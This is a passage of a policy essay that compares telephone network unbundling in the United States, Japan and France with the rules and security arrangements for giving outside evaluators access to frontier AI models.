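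Under Article 2 of its regulation, the European Commission may order the lab to stop logging the Commission's access, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That condition leaves room for a compromise, because the lab can detect theft of the weights without reading the evaluators' questions.

A lab could install a meter that counts outgoing data without reading it and cuts the connection when the day's total reaches one gigabyte. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief would need about 1,000 days to remove the weights. An expert who collects 5,000 answers of about 6 kilobytes each would have 30 megabytes, which she could export on the first day.

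Raw activations take up much more space. If one layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for each word, its activations for 5,000 texts of 1,000 words fill 100 gigabytes. An evaluator would have to analyze them on the lab's computers and take away only the results. The lab could also keep its usual alarms on the storage system that holds the weights, since she would have no reason to open that system.

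The meter wouldn't detect the theft of a small secret, such as a training trick that fits in a sentence. For such cases, the lab's system could encrypt a full record of the evaluator's work and leave the key with an independent security firm. If a secret leaked, the firm could decrypt the record for the relevant hours. The Commission's technicians would need to check that the lab wasn't also keeping a readable copy.

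The regulation's wording is broad enough for the Commission to order the meter turned off too, since a count of outgoing data also tracks the Commission's access. That would be unwise, because if the model leaked during a week with no records, the lab would probably blame the expert, and she would have no way to prove her innocence.

An evaluator under contract has no right to test privately unless the lab agrees. Anyone who publishes results from tests run on a lab's computers should therefore disclose whether the lab could see the questions.

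### A narrow limit or a veto

The FRONTIER Act would require a lab's security rules for verifiers to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. American courts often use that phrase in constitutional cases, where it means roughly that a rule must not restrict much more than its purpose requires.

A rule that verifiers must use the lab's laptops and hardware keys would probably be reasonable. If the verifier had agreed to work on the lab's computers, a ban on reading any activations probably wouldn't be, because it would block safe experiments along with risky ones. The FCC faulted AT&T's ban on attachments for the same reason.

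The bill's wording may also be too narrow. If a verifier gets a model to produce a recipe for a nerve agent, the recipe isn't the lab's trade secret, and it may not count as confidential business information either. Congress should also let labs impose rules to protect public safety.

A lab that gives evaluators access by contract doesn't have to meet any such test. It can refuse a request on security grounds without giving details, and the evaluator has no outside body to appeal to. AT&T, by contrast, had to defend its rules before the FCC and the courts.

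Giving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee a narrow rule. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that one reason was a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off the models for every customer to avoid compliance problems, and restored them on 1 July. Read literally, the order would have excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, which looks for this kind of weakness in safeguards. Whoever sets a security limit should have to publish the criteria and let evaluators appeal.

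### Who should certify an evaluator's security

Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access, under standards that labs and evaluators develop together. If each lab ran its own assessment, a small nonprofit might face five different tests, and a lab that expected a bad report could fail the evaluator to keep it out. AT&T's review group had a similar concern in 1968, that AT&T would raise antitrust questions if it enforced standards against its competitors.

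The registration program suggests a better arrangement, in which a public body would set the standard, independent security firms would test evaluators against it, and every lab would have to accept the certificate. In Europe, the Commission already has part of this job. It must consider an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment, and it may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain those arrangements. In the United States, the Under Secretary could make security a condition of a verifier's license.

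The security standard for an evaluator should depend on what it will hold. An evaluator that works only on the lab's computers mainly needs trustworthy staff and well-protected logins. One that takes transcripts away also needs secure storage. One that wanted its own copy of the weights would need defenses about as good as the lab's, which few could afford.

Labs' contractors should meet the same security standard as evaluators when they handle the same material, just as the telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the registration rules. One Anthropic contractor left a list of the websites its workers could use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models in an open online folder. A lab that demands much stricter security from evaluators than from its contractors should have to explain why.

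Certifiers will sometimes be wrong, as the FCC was about the Phonemate, so they should inspect evaluators without notice and require them to report breaches. A lab with specific evidence of a breach could ask the certifier to suspend the evaluator's access the same day. The certifier would then investigate and, if the evidence proved unsound, restore the access and the lost testing time.

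## What made unbundling succeed or fail

An access rule can set a fair price and sensible security conditions and still achieve little. People who argue over whether telephone unbundling worked often mean different things by "worked". Some mean that entrants got access to the lines, others that customers paid less or got better service, and others that companies kept investing in networks. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

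### Leased lines in the United States

American entrants got access slowly at first. Crandall (1998), in *The 1996 Telecom Act Three Years Later*, counted 4.3 million lines held by entrants in late 1998, about 2.4% of the total. On more than half of these lines, the entrant resold the incumbent's finished service, and only about 250,000 lines were unbundled. Crandall, an economist and early critic of the Act, saw "almost no interest" among entrants in leasing parts of the network.

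That soon changed, according to the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008).

| Lines in millions | December 1999 | June 2004 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased line with the incumbent's switch | 0.5 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Leased line alone | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Entrants' own lines over cable TV networks | 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Entrants' other own lines | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Entrants' share of all lines | 4.3% | 17.8% | 18.1% |

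Most of the growth before 2004 came from entrants leasing a line together with the incumbent's switch, which let them sell telephone service without owning any network. These leases fell by two thirds after the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule that required incumbents to offer them.

Entrants' share of all lines peaked at 19.1% in June 2005. The smallest companies began reporting that month, which raised the figure slightly. Part of the later fall came from reclassifying lines. When AT&T and Verizon, both by then Bell companies, merged with entrants, the FCC began counting those entrants' lines in the Bell companies' territories as incumbents' lines.

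By the first measure, the American mandate worked for about five years. It's much harder to say what customers gained. In June 2004 entrants served 20.9 million lines to homes and small businesses, so many customers were using their new right to choose. But John Mayo, a Georgetown economist writing in Jamison's collection, thinks it is difficult or impossible to isolate the Act's effect on prices, because mobile phones and the internet transformed the industry in the same years.

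Unbundling achieved little in American broadband. Hausman and Sidak (2005) report in *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose* that entrants had roughly 400,000 of the 7.7 million DSL lines (internet connections over telephone wires) in June 2003, or 5.4%. Cable companies had 13.7 million internet customers that year.

The FCC hoped that entrants would lease first and build their own networks later, which is known as the stepping-stone theory. Hausman and Sidak cite MCI as an example, describing it as a long-distance reseller that went on to build a network, although in Jamison's account MCI started with its own microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. There is little sign that entrants in local service moved from leasing to building. Excluding cable companies, which already had a wire into the house and didn't need to lease one, entrants owned 4.1 million lines in December 2000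 and 3.3 million seven years later.

Total investment is a poor guide to the effect of the rules. It rose sharply until 2000 and then collapsed, while incumbents' duty to share changed much less. In a book introduction from Brookings (2005), Crandall describes the stock market bubble behind this rise and fall. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell from over 5,000 in March 2000 to about 1,114 in October 2002, and most of the new local companies went bankrupt. Investment totals can therefore be used to argue for or against unbundling, depending on whether one picks the years before or after 2000.

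### Japan and France

Japan and France are the usual examples of success. In Japan, the former state monopoly NTT had to let rivals use the high-frequency part of its copper lines, and by 2001 the monthly rent was below ¥200. In September that year, Softbank launched a DSL service called Yahoo! BB at an advertised price of ¥2,280 a month before equipment rental, roughly half what established providers charged. Japan had about 70,000 DSL lines in March 2001, 2.4 million a year later and 11 million by March 2004.

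The French entrant Free began selling broadband for €29.99 a month in 2002, when France Télécom's comparable service cost about €45. The regulator had just cut the rent for unbundled lines. Entrants were using about 270,000 of these lines at the end of 2003, 1.6 million a year later and over 6 million by the end of 2008.

Investment held up in both Japan and France. Japanese fiber connections overtook DSL in 2008, even though NTT had to lease fiber to rivals too. In 2006, Free announced that it would spend about €1 billion on its own fiber network, as the stepping-stone theory predicts.

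Japan and France also had advantages besides unbundling. Japan has dense cities, and its government supported fiber with tax breaks and cheap loans. France had little cable television, so entrants leasing telephone lines faced less competition from cable. Still, two large countries got fast take-up and lower prices from leased copper without a visible collapse in network construction, which is evidence against the view that forced sharing can never work.

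What entrants leased probably affected whether unbundling succeeded. Softbank and Free connected their own equipment to the incumbent's copper and could offer faster service than the incumbent did. An American entrant that leased the switch as well was selling much the same telephone service as the incumbent. Softbank and Free were also selling a service most households didn't have yet, while American entrants had to win customers from an incumbent in a U.S. market that shrank from 192 million telephone lines at the end of 2000 to 158 million at the end of 2007.

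### Why the studies disagree

Hausman and Sidak examined whether unbundling had delivered the benefits regulators promised, such as lower retail prices and later network building, in the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Canada and Germany. They concluded that it had failed to achieve its goals. Vodafone commissioned the work and, as a mobile operator, had its own interest in how far regulators could force companies to share.

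A more serious problem is that the article appeared in 2005, when take-up in Britain was only beginning and New Zealand had not yet ordered full unbundling.

In 2012 Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller published a study of more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years. They compared investment with an index of how strictly each country regulated access. Where regulation was stricter, incumbents and individual entrants invested less, but entrants as a group invested more because there were more of them. They also found that regulators tended to tighten access rules after an incumbent had invested heavily, which gives an incumbent that expects this a reason to invest less.

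This study is the best evidence for the investment objection, because it covers many countries and allows for investment affecting regulation as well as the reverse. But it relies on an index of rules, so a country can get credit for a duty that its incumbent is evading, as Telekomunikacja Polska did for years. The study also doesn't measure what customers gained.

In a 2015 study, Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven followed more than 5,000 British local exchange areas from 2005 to 2009. Entry through unbundled lines raised the share of households with broadband only in the early years, but it continued to raise speeds after that because entrants offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable raised both the share of households with broadband and speeds.

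Following the same areas over time is a strong design because it controls for lasting differences between places such as central London and a Welsh valley. But it can miss gains that spread across the country. If an entrant in Leeds pushes BT to cut its national price, customers in places with no entrant benefit too, so comparing places would not reveal the gain. The results also come from one country in Openreach's early years.

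A 2010 review by Harvard's Berkman Center, which the FCC had commissioned, compared broadband take-up, speeds and prices across wealthy countries and looked at the policies behind them. It concluded that open access had played a central part in most of the countries that did well, including Japan and France. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank opposed to forced sharing, replied that the draft review's own statistical model, properly run, showed access rules reducing broadband use. The review's case histories don't depend on that model, but successful countries did many things at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of open access from the rest. The FCC did not bring unbundling back in its broadband plan that year.

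Much of the disagreement about unbundling comes from studies measuring different things. Suppose a new access rule leads an incumbent to invest €100 million a year less, while entrants invest €60 million more and 4 million customers each save €5 a month. A study of investment would find a loss of €40 million a year, and a study of prices would find a gain of €240 million. Both would be right about that year, and the remaining dispute would be whether the lower investment will leave customers with a worse network later.

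Unbundling also does less good where most homes already have a cable connection, because a leased telephone line adds a third or fourth choice. Cable companies in the United States could offer internet service to 88% of households by the end of 2003, so results from there don't transfer easily to France.

### Why American leasing collapsed

The Benton Institute's *Lessons Learned from the US Unbundling Experience* summarizes a paper that gives three reasons American unbundling ended. Policymakers had unrealistic hopes that entrants would build new local networks, incumbents had to give up customers without any lasting benefit in return, and cable, mobile and internet calling gave people other ways to make calls. Other writers blame lawsuits, or the idea of forced sharing itself.

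According to FCC figures, leases of a line with a switch fell by 68% between June 2004 and December 2007, while leases of a line alone fell by 5%. Both kinds of entrant faced the same new technologies, but the court ruling ended only the right to lease the switch. In the first 18 months, leases with a switch fell by 6.3 million, while cable companies gained only 1.8 million telephone lines. So the ruling looks like the main cause of the sudden drop. The comparison isn't perfect, because entrants that leased a line alone probably served more businesses, which were slower to move to cable or mobile. Mergers also removed some leases from the count.

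After the ruling, incumbents were still willing to lease, but for more than the regulated price, which had been about $14 to $15 a month for the line and switch. Hausman and Sidak report that SBC, another Bell company, offered the pair for $22 and Verizon for $20 to $24. Deutsche Bank thought AT&T, then an entrant in local service, would agree to pay $17 to $18.

The Bell companies' reward for opening their networks to rivals was permission to sell long distance, which they won state by state from the end of 1999. Leases that included a switch kept growing until mid-2004, so the national figures show no sign that the companies shut rivals out as soon as they had the reward. But they kept fighting the rules in court, and after 2003 they had little left to lose by winning because they already had the reward.

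**Legal uncertainty.** In R Street's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2*, Thierer counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in the FCC's three main sharing orders and argues that the resulting litigation set back investment for a time. That is plausible for building, since companies have reason to put off installing a switch while a court decides whether rivals can rent one cheaply. It doesn't explain the leasing figures before 2004, because entrants leased more lines every year, even during the worst of the litigation.

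Unrealistic hopes explain why so little competition remained when the leasing stopped. Entrants had built few lines of their own, and the surviving competition came from cable and mobile companies.

Crandall concluded in the Brookings book that forced leasing itself was "an exercise in futility". Jamison's reason is that a company built on its rival's network has trouble offering anything different. This is a good criticism of leasing the switch but a weak one of leasing bare copper, as Softbank and Free showed.

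Even people who ran the policy aren't sure why it failed. Blair Levin, the FCC's chief of staff when it wrote the rules, said at a 2026 anniversary event that the hope behind them collapsed when the FCC "pulled the plug on sharing around 2004". Whether cable and mobile made the collapse inevitable or it was a policy failure "remains debatable", according to Community Networks' *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished*. The court ruling most likely ended the leasing a few years before falling demand for fixed telephones would have.

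### The 2026 debate over an AI commission

Reed Hundt, the FCC's former chairman, and his critics make different proposals for AI, but their accounts of unbundling overlap. In Jamison's volume, Hundt accepts that local and long-distance companies never took much of each other's business, and says that only AT&T really tried. His evidence of success comes mostly from other 1990s policies, such as the sale of mobile licenses and the program that connected schools to the internet. Jamison and Thierer credit deregulation, rather than the sharing rules, for the successes.

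Mobile service is the best test of who is right. Jamison writes that it thrived because the Act left it largely alone. But Hundt points out that the FCC limited how many frequencies one company could buy and set a very low price for connecting mobile calls to landlines, about a tenth of a cent a minute. Without that low price, the incumbents could have charged a new mobile company a lot to reach almost everyone its customers wanted to call. Mobile companies were free to design and price their own service, but they also relied on compulsory access to the old network. That access was a simple connection at a simple price, which is much easier to enforce than sharing a switch.

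Hundt's other argument is about the FCC, which asked Congress to write deadlines into the Act, hired about 400 people in the mid-1990s, including economists from leading universities, and by May 1997 had finished the rules the Act required. Hundt thinks the industry had expected the rules to take two or three years longer. He wants an AI commission with the same kind of staff, and says no government body now deals with AI comprehensively.

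An agency can write rules quickly and still leave people without rules they can rely on. The Supreme Court threw out the FCC's sharing list in 1999, and the courts didn't accept a replacement until 2006. Hundt nevertheless describes the 1999 decision as a vindication.

A 1983 law gave the FCC 12 months to decide on proposals for new technologies, and Thierer says the agency mostly ignored it. Regulators, like incumbents, need a penalty for missing a deadline. Thierer would go much further and close the FCC, and he warns Congress not to let the FCC become a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission".

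Jamison's main argument applies poorly to evaluators. He sees competition as a way of discovering what customers want, which a regulator can't plan in advance. An evaluator with access to a model doesn't plan products, and the lab can still build what it likes. His warning about fixed categories applies better. If labs learn to build models with the same dangerous abilities using a tenth of the computing in the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the Act won't cover those models unless someone can lower the threshold quickly.

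### When the purpose is inspection

The three measures of success must be adapted for AI. Access counts as delivered if evaluators can run the experiments their questions require. The public gains if a finding leads a lab or a government to act differently, for example by delaying a release or fixing a hole in a monitoring system. Investment holds up if labs keep developing useful models and, just as important, keep studying them.

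The usual objection to unbundling, that it discourages investment, is much weaker for safety evaluations, because evaluators don't compete with the lab and nobody wants them to build their own frontier models.

The problem Grajek and Röller found, that regulation tightens after firms invest, could still arise with AI labs. Suppose one lab spends $20 million on tools for reading activations, and the regulator then orders it to open those tools to evaluators. A second lab gets a lighter order because it has built no tools to share. It has saved money and avoided scrutiny, which gives other labs a reason not to build such tools either. A regulator should therefore ask both labs to answer the same safety questions, and make the second provide some way of answering them. Labs might also write fewer candid incident reports if they know outsiders will read them, so the law would have to require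 certain records.

In another respect, the stakes are higher for model access than they were for telephones. When network leasing collapsed in the United States, customers could switch to cable or mobile phones, and the country had 249 million mobile subscriptions by the end of 2007. An evaluator denied access to a closed model has no comparable substitute.

Speed matters much more for access to models than it did for access to telephone lines. A copper line leased in 1999 was still useful in 2004. If a lab replaces its main model every six months, the 462 days a Bell company took on average to reach an agreement with AT&T would outlast two models. The ten years the FCC needed to produce lawful sharing rules would span about twenty models. Even in Japan, the fastest of the successes, DSL needed about a year to take off after entrants got workable terms. An evaluator who has to negotiate separately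 for each model will usually get access too late, so the duty to provide access should apply to the lab and cover whatever model it is training or using at the time.

A regulator's staff would also have to keep up with the technology. Telephone networks changed slowly enough for an official to learn about lines and switches over several years of hearings. An official deciding whether a lab's substitute for raw activations is good enough needs to understand this year's models, and most people who understand them work for labs or evaluators. Hundt's hiring drive is encouraging, though the FCC was already a large agency with 1,750 people when he began.

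### Which conditions rest on more than one country

| Condition for success | Telephone evidence | Importance for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| A price that access seekers can afford | Japan, France and Britain | High, but someone else can pay |
| A serious threat to the incumbent | Britain and Poland | High |
| A new service to sell | Japan, France and Britain, with the United States as the contrast | None |
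| A reward for opening up | Mainly the United States; New Zealand's fiber subsidy is similar | Possibly high, if a government can find one |
| Rules that survive in court | The United States | High |
| A technical adjudicator who decides quickly | Britain | High |

The conditions supported by evidence from several countries are less certain than they appear. Britain introduced its reforms too close together for us to tell which of them mattered. France and Japan each cut the price of renting lines just as demand for broadband was taking off, so it is hard to tell how much the cuts contributed to broadband's growth.

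The evidence for the last two conditions is thin in another way. Comparing leases with and without a switch shows fairly well that losing in court can end access, but the evidence comes from a single ruling in one country. Early growth under Britain's adjudicator is suggestive, but it started from a very low base. The case for greater speed and a more expert regulator in AI rests mainly on how fast models change, since none of these countries had to inspect something that would be obsolete in six months.
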